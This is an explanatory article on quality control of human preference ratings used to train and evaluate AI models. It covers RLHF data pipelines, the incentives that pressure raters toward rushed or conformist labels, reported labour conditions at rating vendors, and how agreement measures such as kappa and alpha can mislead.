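# Quality control of human ratings for AI: what agreement, audits and disagreement reveal about rushed or distorted judgements

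## How human ratings are used to train and test AI models

Human ratings are judgements that people make, usually for pay, about an AI model's output, such as which of two answers is better or whether an answer is safe. AI developers use them to train models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce more of what people preferred, and cite them as evidence that a finished model is good, or better than a rival. Raters are also called annotators, labellers or crowd workers. Quality control of ratings means checking whether raters really considered each item and whether they judged what the developer wanted them to judge.

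Human ratings are currently used both to train and to test AI models. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic says that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data as part of the training corpus.

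### From the prompt to the developer

Human ratings are usually collected on preference pairs, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In an invented example, a user writes that their father has just started on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and feels dizzy when he stands up. Response 1 is a four-hundred-word explanation of how the drug works and its side effects. Response 2 is eighty words long and advises that he get up slowly and that someone ring the pharmacist or doctor today about the dose.

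Companies rarely disclose what they do with such a pair. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, calls the collection and processing of this data the most opaque part of the modern training pipeline, and names the HelpSteer datasets of the chip maker NVIDIA as the best open examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 pairs. The prompts came from two collections of real chatbot conversations, and two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five raters then judged each pair independently. Each rater either chose one of six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), with no neutral step, or marked neither response as valid. Raters also explained their judgement in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models.

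NVIDIA bought these ratings from vendors, companies that find and manage raters for AI developers. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for other languages. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part.

Some projects add a reviewer, often just another rater, who approves each piece of work or sends it back. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the pseudonymous circe describes a friend's work for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, where other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem he wrote. Reviews made up half of workers' tasks and paid $25 an hour, compared with the advertised $50. His project involved writing mathematics problems, but projects that ask raters to compare answers can use reviewers in the same way.

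In the last step, the developer filters the ratings. The NVIDIA team dropped any pair in which at least one rater had found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Suppose five raters score the lisinopril pair −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The closest three are −2, −2 and −1, their mean is −1.67, and the dataset records −2, "Response 1 is better". Two of the five raters preferred the short answer, one of them more strongly than anyone preferred the long one. The filter discards both of their ratings, whether they were careless or were the only two who knew something about the drug.

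### Two uses for one label

The developer can now use the pair to train a reward model, a model that predicts which response people would prefer. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, connects these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

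In words, the probability that a person prefers A is the exponential of A's reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With equal rewards the probability is 50%; a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. A label in favour of Response 1 therefore pushes its reward up relative to that of Response 2. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that earn high rewards. (A common variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.)

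The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing Response 1. A rater who found the long answer more useful gives the same label as one who chose it only for its length.

Testing uses nearly the same set-up, except that the two responses come from a finished model and a competitor, and the developer counts how often raters prefer the new model. If they pick its response in 540 of 1,000 pairs, its win rate is 54%. Arena, which began as a public leaderboard built on pairwise votes, now runs such comparisons for companies. According to Lambert, its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching that service.

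### What each party can see

When a rating is submitted, only the rater knows whether they read both responses carefully, which takes several minutes for the lisinopril pair. Their pay depends on things that are easier to measure. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports in its ethics statement that Scale AI sets rates by project, expertise and regional cost of living. The vendor Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

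A reviewer sees the label and the justification, and can catch gibberish or a justification that contradicts the label. The reviewer cannot tell whether the rater compared the answers before writing the justification, or picked one without comparing them and then wrote something plausible about it.

The vendor sees more than the developer because it holds the time records and ratings of everyone on the project, but the developer is its customer. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, delivered in several batches, with much of the early material thrown out while the two sides settle on goals and methods. Developers do reject data, then, but a vendor in that position has a strong reason to remove the faults its customer would notice and less reason to look for others.

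Even developers who commission ratings can struggle to explain the distribution of the labels they receive. In the NVIDIA data, raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near −2 and +2, while ratings from Translated clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. Outsiders usually have much less information. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figure in Google's Gemini papers for the volume of preference data and no mention of whether Google filtered it.

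Economists use the term moral hazard for situations in which taking care requires effort from one party, while another party wants that care but cannot observe it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to raters and developers. Even if bad ratings make a worse model, the developer cannot trace a disappointing result to a particular rater who skimmed, because it pools the work of many raters, often mixes in data from other sources, and learns how the model performs only later and through dozens of different metrics.

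### The effort rate

Standard training methods treat every label as a considered judgement. Liu and colleagues replace that assumption with a simple one about effort. With probability η (the Greek letter eta) the rater really considers the item and answers accordingly. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. The number η is the effort rate: 1 for someone who considers every item, 0 for someone who considers none. If a share p of careful readers would choose Response 2, the probability that this rater chooses it is

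P(Response 2) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

A rater with η = 0.8 who labels 1,000 pairs considers about 800 of them and chooses at random on the other 200 or so. About half of the random choices match what the rater would have chosen after considering the pair. Carelessness therefore changes around 100 labels, which look no different from the other 900.

A label that goes against the majority may still be a considered judgement. Suppose that 90% of careful readers would choose Response 2. Our rater, who flips a coin on 20% of pairs, chooses Response 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82 and Response 1 with probability 0.18. Coin flips contribute 0.10 of that 0.18, and considered judgements contribute 0.08. If the rater chooses Response 1, there is therefore a 44% chance that they read the pair and preferred that response. When careful readers split evenly (p = ½), the rater chooses each response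 with probability ½ for every value of η, so the label carries no information about effort.

Preference ratings often lack the kind of correct answer that older labelling tasks have. If people disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog or a wolf, a zoologist can settle the dispute. Lambert gives his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots, and asks which is better, a question no expert can settle in the same way. The closest thing to a correct answer is the proportion p of careful readers who prefer one of the poems. If p is 70%, three careful readers will all agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and in the remaining 63% one of them will appear to have made an error. Liu and colleagues cite research that puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, but without an answer key it is hard to say how much of such a figure is carelessness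 and how much is honest difference of taste. Many pairs do contain something checkable, such as a wrong dose, and some differ so plainly in quality that nearly everyone would agree.

### Faults that are not coin flips

The effort-rate model is useful because it is simple, but its assumptions about raters are somewhat charitable. Liu and colleagues have in mind people who are tired or find the task too hard, and they assume that η is the same for every item, so a rater is as likely to skim an eighty-word answer as a four-hundred-word one. More importantly, the model leaves out the fact that people who stop judging rarely choose their ratings at random.

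Raters may replace judgement with a simple rule, such as always picking the longer response. A rater who does this needs two seconds for the lisinopril pair, chooses Response 1, and would choose it again tomorrow. Their effort rate is zero, but their choices aren't random, and a second rater with the same habit will agree with them on every pair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data, along with a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. Both can affect even people who read every word.

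Raters may also paste the two answers into another AI and submit its verdict. Mint quotes a Mercor spokeswoman as saying that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a Google project at Scale AI between March 2023 and April 2024 on which contributors submitted gibberish and GPT-generated reasoning, and in many cases were still paid. Scale AI disputes the story and says, in a statement reproduced in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. If so, the vendor knew about a problem that never appeared in the delivered data.

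Raters who get help from an AI break the rules only where a project forbids it. NVIDIA forbade it, whereas *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another preference-data project, let its raters consult search engines and the leading chatbots. Even permitted help can distort the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters on subjective labelling tasks. Raters who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster than the others but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. A developer who wants human opinion may therefore get labels that are recorded as human but are closer to the model's output.

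Conformity to a reviewer is harder to call a fault, because it depends on whose view the developer wants. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, to their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own judgements, with a soft cut-off at 75%. On a project like that, a rater who works out what the researchers would say is doing the job. But if the developer wants to know what worried relatives find useful, the same behaviour distorts the data. A rater might compare two responses carefully and prefer Response 2, but mark Response 1 because the reviewer sent back a similar choice last week.

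Raters who make an effort on every item can still give wrong labels if they lack the knowledge to judge the answers. In a 2023 Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, Google contract workers described assessing answers on medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, under deadlines as short as three minutes. Google's training documents included an example in which workers had to judge a chatbot's dosage advice for lisinopril, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Vendors have since sought specialists, and NVIDIA's project required a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience for code. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a degree in chemistry does not qualify anyone to judge a cardiology question.

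Most of these cases depend on the difference between reliability and validity. Ratings are reliable if a second round would reproduce them, and valid if they measure what the developer meant to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters can read the word "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. In a hypothetical case, a developer means "actionable" but a rater understands "informative". She sees 50 pairs of responses twice, a week apart, and gives the same answer on 48 of them, a repeat consistency of 96%. In 30 of the pairs, the more informative response is also the more actionable one. In the other 20, including the lisinopril pair, her reading of the instructions nearly always leads her to the wrong response, even though she would score very well on any measure of effort or consistency.

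A quality team has a few measures to work with: how often raters agree with one another and with an expert, how well they answer questions with known answers, how often they repeat themselves, and how long they take. Which of these faults would show up in those measures?

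## What raters are paid and penalised for

A project's rules can help identify which rating faults are likely. A rater who earns nothing after the fifth minute of a task has reason to cut different corners from one who could lose the job over one bad review. Raters report time caps, no pay for work beyond the cap, pay that depends on approval, removal for low scores and limits on skipping unfamiliar topics. Nearly all of this comes from workers' own accounts, which are better evidence that a rule exists than of how often it leads to a wrong rating.

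### What the rules reward

Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour on a project that pays for at most five minutes per pair. If she spends the eight minutes she needs to judge a pair properly, she earns $1.25, or $9.38 an hour. If she skims it in four minutes, she earns $1.00 and keeps her full hourly rate.

Short pairs of answers don't create this problem. At 240 words a minute, she can read both lisinopril answers, 480 words in all, in two minutes, which leaves her three to think and write a justification. Two 1,500-word answers about tenancy law would take her twelve and a half minutes to read once.

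A time cap therefore lowers effort more on long items than on short ones, whereas the simple effort-rate model assumes effort is even across items. Suppose that half of 1,000 pairs are short and half are too long to read within the cap, and that the rater considers every short pair and flips a coin on every long one. Her average effort rate is 0.5. About 250 of her labels, all on long pairs, differ from the ones she would have given after reading. A developer couldn't use her 500 labels on long pairs to learn which model writes better long answers, because those labels are random.

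Pay that depends on approval also tempts raters to choose the label they think the reviewer favours over their own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project pays $2 for each accepted rating. A rater prefers Response 2 but suspects that the reviewer favours Response 1. She expects the reviewer to accept Response 1 95% of the time and Response 2 60% of the time, so she would expect to earn an average of $1.90 for choosing Response 1 and $1.20 for honestly choosing Response 2.

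Suppose any rejected rating also carries a 1% chance of getting her removed from a project on which she could still earn $1,500. The expected loss from removal is $6.00 for the honest label (0.4 × 0.01 × $1,500) and $0.75 for the other, which adds $5.25 to the 70 cents she already loses by being honest. This gives her a much stronger motive to guess the reviewer's opinion than the pay per item would suggest. The same pressure can help when the reviewer is right, for instance about a wrong dose, because it gives her a reason to check.

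A rater can also hedge on a six-step scale. If the reviewer accepts any score within three points of their own, and the rater can't tell whether the reviewer will give −2 or +2, a −1 always passes but a −2 passes only half the time. When a project makes raters settle their differences before submitting, they also have to satisfy one another, and agreement rises whether or not anyone has read more carefully.

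### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic is an outsourcing firm whose staff rate answers from Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Many of its "super raters" hold advanced degrees. According to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025), those GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through another contractor earned as little as $18 to $22 for the same tasks. Raters also described strict time limits that made them put speed before quality. Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, a summary of reporting by the magazine WIRED, puts the limit at about five minutes per task. That would be enough time for the lisinopril pair, but not for the tenancy answers or for checking an unfamiliar drug against a reliable source.

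In December 2024 the raters also lost most of their freedom to skip a prompt. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes the change, citing internal guidelines that TechCrunch had seen. Under the old guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new wording, which Android Authority also quotes, was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

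Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only what they understood.

That is a reasonable reply if the raters score each quality separately, because someone with no medical training can still see that an answer is badly laid out. The reply is weaker if raters also have to give one overall preference, because they may then choose between two medical answers by their layout. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts, 200 of them outside the raters' knowledge, and the two models are equally accurate. On the 800 familiar prompts, the raters judge accuracy and split 400 to 400. On the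 other 200, they go by layout, and the new model's answers are always tidier. The new model therefore wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 60%.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would leave that figure at 60%, because a shared preference for tidy answers doesn't cancel out the way random choices do. But if the raters' notes stay attached to their scores, the developer can set the 200 prompts aside and see the even split. The effect of the new rule depends on what Google does with the notes. Ratings that are never used in training can still influence a model if the developer uses them to decide which version to release.

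In September 2025 more than 200 of these contractors lost their jobs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, some heard that the project was in a "ramp-down", while others suspected that complaints about pay and conditions were the reason. Particle News reports that at least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, alleging that they lost their jobs for organising. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed these people and were responsible for their working conditions, but according to Engadget the instruction about skipping came from Google. A rater can therefore receive a rule from one company and fear dismissal by another, without either company having to take responsibility for the combined effect.

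### A union survey of US data workers

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* quantifies some of these complaints. The union's Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and held 15 in-depth interviews. Many projects assign each task an average estimated time. More than half of the respondents who worked to such an estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The two organisations describe time pressure, poor training and unclear evaluation metrics as part of workers' wider lack of control over their work.

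Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Some 26% spent more than eight hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting reduce effective pay to $11.76 an hour. Such a worker has good reason to accept whatever task appears rather than return it as unsuitable.

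These percentages may be biased. The union wants to organise raters, so evidence of bad conditions helps its case, and workers chose whether to answer. In a random sample of 160, a result of 87% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for differences between people who answer a union survey and people who ignore it.

Suppose workers who have a given problem are three times as likely to respond as those who don't. A survey result of 87% would then correspond to 69% of all workers, and a result of 50% to only 25%. The true share with inadequate training would be as low as half only if the affected workers were nearly seven times as likely to respond. Inadequate training would therefore still affect a majority of workers even with considerable self-selection, whereas the problem with time estimates could affect only a minority.

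There might also be an opposite bias if workers with complaints are afraid to voice them. Levario, who led a team of Google raters at GlobalLogic, told Fortune (2025) that the company introduced a new "social spaces" policy after he circulated a questionnaire from the Alphabet Workers Union about pay and working conditions.

If people answered honestly, the survey shows that the problem exists, since 87% of the 160 respondents, or about 139 people, reported it. It cannot give a rate for the industry. It also cannot show that any rating was wrong, because it asked whether workers felt they had too little time and did not count their errors. The two organisations also say that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems. That's plausible, but showing it would require comparing the ratings themselves.

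### Time cuts and monitoring on expert platforms

AI developers now also buy much of this work from platforms that recruit professionals. One such platform, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many of them write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer must meet, and others use the rubrics to score a model's responses. A hurried rubric can do more damage than a hurried rating, since a missing criterion affects every response scored with that rubric.

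The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, which also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Nearly all said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay fell. One of them, a retail specialist, had to invent requests that AI models would fail. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the monitoring software, and asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they would fail it. She then had another chatbot check whether the text sounded machine-written and, if it did, make it sound more human.

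Another worker on Mercor, a television writer whom the feature calls Chris, kept doing the work himself but falsified his time. Insightful recorded his hours to the second, and the company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. He therefore read the instructions with the software switched off, and when he ran over the limit he stopped the timer and carried on unpaid. His log understated how long the work took, even if the work was excellent. If he logged three and a half hours for a task that took five, a manager reading the log would think that experts could meet the limit and might conclude that there was room for another cut.

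The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop cheating, by which they mean using AI. Their concern about cheating is reasonable, since the retail specialist did use chatbots. But she turned to them after the time cuts, and she evaded the software without much trouble.

bianet interviewed a communications specialist, under the name Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time for each task. She received no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time, and she went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. New tasks disappeared within seconds. Under those conditions a rater who stops to re-read an answer risks losing the next task as well as the extra minutes. Victoria also described shifting guidelines and team leads who rarely answered questions, while colleagues worried that one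 poorly rated task could end their contracts.

Workers often can't tell why a contract ended. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, says she was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, each time without explanation. Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. Outlier's terms let it suspend pay during an investigation and close an account immediately for any reason, according to findings by the Yale researcher Julián Posada reported in Infobae. A rater who doesn't know which measure led to a colleague's dismissal will try to look good on all of them, including speed, on-screen activity and agreement with reviewers.

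Pay can also fall between projects. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor ended a large project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and offered contractors a new one at $16, 24% less. Mercor said some of the details were inaccurate and stressed that the work is temporary. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that Outlier contractors complained of pay cuts and long unpaid onboarding.

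These accounts support one another, but journalists tend to hear from people with something to report, and 30 interviews are few next to Mercor's 30,000 contractors. Some workers do well. Dzieza mentions a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, in a passage of his feature reprinted by Longreads, and Infobae notes that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States. The accounts show that sharp time cuts and hidden hours occur on these platforms, but not how common they are.

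### What the lawsuits add

By mid-November 2026, court cases had produced allegations and one proposed settlement, but no published finding on working conditions. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, the company and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. Infobae reports that they deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. By 17 November, the court had provisionally approved the deal but had not given its final decision. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the payment does not prove the claims.

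*White v. Mercor*, filed in Texas in May 2026, bears more directly on quality control. The plaintiff alleges that Mercor sets pay rates, controls hours and watches screens through Insightful, and that it deducted hours before paying. Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). The court ruled on that request on 12 November, but the text of the ruling was not yet public on 16 November.

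Mercor faced at least seven other class actions by April 2026, after a data breach. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims.

The plaintiffs in these cases want back pay or damages for lost privacy. Neither claim requires a court to decide whether anyone's ratings were accurate. But if the allegation about deducted hours is true, paid hours would understate the time people spent, so a quality team should be careful with the platform's time records.

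### Reviewers and vendors

In the account of Outlier that circe published, reviewers were fellow workers paid half the advertised rate. Hourly targets can also discourage reviewers from rejecting poor ratings. Suppose approving a rating takes two minutes, rejecting one with written reasons takes eight, and 30% of ratings deserve rejection. A conscientious reviewer then averages 3.8 minutes per rating and completes about 16 an hour, while one who approves everything completes 30. If the project expects 20 an hour, the conscientious reviewer misses the target, while the other meets it and the project records a 100% approval rate for them. Counting the faults reviewers find would instead encourage them to reject ratings over trivial points.

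Vendors have more money at stake. bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at roughly $2 billion a year as of June 2026, or about $5.5 million a day. More than $4 million a day goes to contractors, which leaves at most about $1.5 million for everything else. A 10% cut in paid time would save about $400,000 a day and increase what is left by roughly a quarter. This estimate is rough because the revenue and contractor figures come from different months. The vendor keeps the saving if it charges a fixed price per task, but the client keeps it if it pays by the hour. In Victoria's account, the client cut the time.

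The vendor also has to show its customer that the ratings are good, and it often calculates the quality score itself. It can raise that score by improving the ratings, but also by having an easier sample checked, telling reviewers to be lenient, or removing the raters that reviewers disagree with most often.

Vendors do sort their raters this way. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* recounts that Scale AI kept spreadsheets labelling contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Removing people who submit nonsense is useful. But suppose ten raters each label the same number of pairs. Eight match the reviewers 90% of the time and two match them 70%, for an average of 86%. If the vendor removes those two, the average rises to 90%. As with the outvoted raters of the lisinopril pair, the two may have been careless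 or better informed than the rest. The customer sees the same four-point rise in either case, and would have to read some of the disputed pairs to find out which was true.

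## Measuring agreement between raters

Quality teams often look at agreement first because it doesn't require an answer key or an expert. Two people rate the same items without seeing each other's labels, and the team counts how often they match. The result is easy to misread, because two raters choosing between two options will match about half the time if they guess at random, and can match every time if they share a bad habit.

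### The agreement rate, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Both choose Response 1 on 45 pairs, and both choose Response 2 on 30. Only Ana chooses Response 1 on another 20, and only Ben chooses it on the last 5. Their agreement rate is the share of pairs on which they make the same choice, (45 + 30) / 100 = 75%.

Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Ana chose Response 1 on 65% of pairs and Ben on 50%. If each had picked at random in those proportions, they would have matched on 0.65 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 50% of pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

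κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement rate and P_e is the rate expected by chance, so κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels on the same item differ, which is 25% here. D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Ana and Ben produced 200 labels, 115 for Response 1 and 85 for Response 2, so D_e = 2 × 115 × 85 / (200 × 199) = 49.1% and α = 0.49. For two raters with complete data, alpha is nearly the same as Cohen's kappa, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent. But kappa uses each rater's own proportions and alpha pools them, so the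 gap between them widens when one rater favours Response 1 more than the other does.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. If three people label an item and one disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs of labels differ, so the item contributes a disagreement of 2/3. The calculation excludes items with only one label.

On a graded scale, a small disagreement should count for less than a large one. For example, Ana might score half the pairs −3 and half +3, while Ben gives −2 wherever she gives −3 and +2 wherever she gives +3. They never give the same score, so their agreement rate and their ordinary kappa are both zero. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Their average squared difference is 1, compared with 13 if Ben's scores were shuffled at random, so weighted κ = 1 − 1/13 ≈ 0.92. Because the same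 labels can give such different results, a weighted kappa from one project is hard to compare with an unweighted one from another.

The choice of measure depends mostly on who labelled what. The table draws on the overview by James.

| Data | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, same items, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa | Unstable when label shares are uneven |
| Two raters, graded scale | Weighted kappa | Depends on the chosen weights |
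| Three or more raters, same number of labels on each item | Fleiss' kappa | Cannot handle missing labels |
| Any number of raters, with or without gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the chosen distance between labels |

Teams don't always follow this scheme. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) chose weighted kappa over alpha for *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, because few of their 1,000 raters had labelled the same items. Alpha also handles limited overlap between raters, so either measure would have been defensible.

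### When one label is rare

All of these measures work poorly for safety ratings because most items are harmless. Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers and each flags 5 as unsafe, with no flagged answer in common. They disagree on 10 answers and agree that the other 90 are fine, so their agreement rate is 90%.

If two raters each mark 5% of answers as unsafe, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of answers by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, and alpha is also −0.05. A manager who sees only the 90% would think the safety check was working well, although the two raters never agreed that an answer was unsafe.

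Statisticians sometimes complain that kappa is too low for such lopsided data. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which for two labels is twice the product of their overall shares, or 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% here. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. This fairly describes how consistently the raters pass harmless answers, but it is a poor guide to whether they can find unsafe ones, which is normally why the developer hired them. It also helps to report the raw counts: the raters flagged 10 answers between them, but never the same one.

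Kappa is also unstable in a sample this small. Each answer that both raters flagged would raise it by 0.21, so a single chance match would take it from −0.05 to 0.16. With 1,000 answers, each rater would flag about 50, and one more match would barely change kappa.

A milder version of the problem probably affects the HelpSteer2 data. Raters scored each response for coherence from 0 to 4, and the average was 3.64. Even after filtering, weighted kappa was only 0.43 for coherence, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. When nearly every response is coherent, raters have little variation to agree about.

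### Why agreement cannot measure effort

In the effort-rate model from Liu and colleagues, where p is the share of careful raters who prefer Response 2, a rater with effort rate η chooses it with probability

q = ½ + η(p − ½)

Two such raters, working independently, both choose Response 2 with probability q² and both choose Response 1 with probability (1 − q)². Adding these gives

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + 2(q − ½)² = ½ + 2η²(p − ½)²

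If raters are fully careful (η = 1) and the pairs split careful people 80/20, two raters agree with probability ½ + 2 × 0.09 = 68%. If raters guess on a quarter of items (η = 0.75) but the pairs are easier and split careful people 90/10, the probability is ½ + 2 × 0.5625 × 0.16, which is also 68%.

Correcting for chance doesn't distinguish the two cases. If Response 1 and Response 2 win equally often overall, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36 in both. Hiring a hundred raters for each pair doesn't help either, because q is 0.8 in both cases, so the labels would split about 80/20. Checking a rater against an expert removes one of the two unknown effort rates, but p is still unknown.

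Agreement sets a lower limit on effort if careless raters choose at random. If careful raters always agreed, so that all disagreement came from guessing, a 68% agreement rate would mean that raters considered 60% of the items (η = 0.6). The true share is therefore between 60% and 100%, which is a wide range for a team deciding whether to renew a contract.

Real datasets mix easy pairs with close calls. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which gathered many ratings for each pair of answers to open-ended questions, found that raters' choices on some pairs were spread almost evenly across the options. Careful raters would also agree 68% of the time if they were unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Many labels per pair would help distinguish these raters from ones who guess on a quarter of items, because the guessers would choose the favoured response at most 87.5% of the time and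 so couldn't be near-unanimous on any pair. Five matching labels are only weak evidence of careful rating, since five guessers would all pick an obviously better response about half the time (0.875⁵ = 51%).

When the choice is close, agreement rates barely differ between careful and careless raters. If careful people split 55/45 on each pair, two careful raters agree on 50.5% of pairs, and two who choose at random agree on 50%. Liu and colleagues estimate that most pairs in PKU, a public dataset, are close to an even split.

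Agreement is somewhat better for comparing raters. If two raters have different effort rates, the η² in the formula becomes the product of their rates. Suppose Ana matches the rest of the team on 68% of pairs and Ben matches them on 59% of the same pairs. She is 18 points above chance and he is 9, so under the model, his effort rate is half of hers. But he might instead read every word and have less common tastes, which would give the same 59%.

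### Raters who share a shortcut

Coin flips pull agreement down. A shared shortcut pushes it up, and here the agreement rate points in the wrong direction.

Suppose one response is clearly better in each of 100 pairs, and the better response is also the longer one in 60 of them. Two raters who always pick the longer response agree on all 100 pairs but are right on only 60. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A team that kept the pair of raters with the higher agreement would therefore keep the less accurate pair, who chose by length without reading the responses.

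Kappa is also higher for the shortcut raters than for the careful raters if the longer response appears first half the time. The shortcut raters then choose Response 1 and Response 2 equally often, and their kappa is 1, compared with 0.36 for the careful raters. The team can check for this by relabelling each choice as "longer" or "shorter". All 100 of each shortcut rater's choices are then "longer", so chance agreement is 100% and kappa becomes 0 divided by 0, which should prompt a closer look. Each careful rater would pick the longer response on about 56 of the 100 pairs (48 of the 60 where it is better and 8 of the 40 where it isn't).

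Time pressure can lead raters to judge some pairs carefully and others by a shortcut. Suppose both careful raters start using the length shortcut on the same half of the pairs, perhaps those too long to read within the time limit, and length is as good a guide on those pairs as on the rest. Their agreement rises from 68% to 84%, while their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement for this reason. A rise in agreement after a time cut is therefore not evidence that the cut was harmless.

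### Published agreement rates

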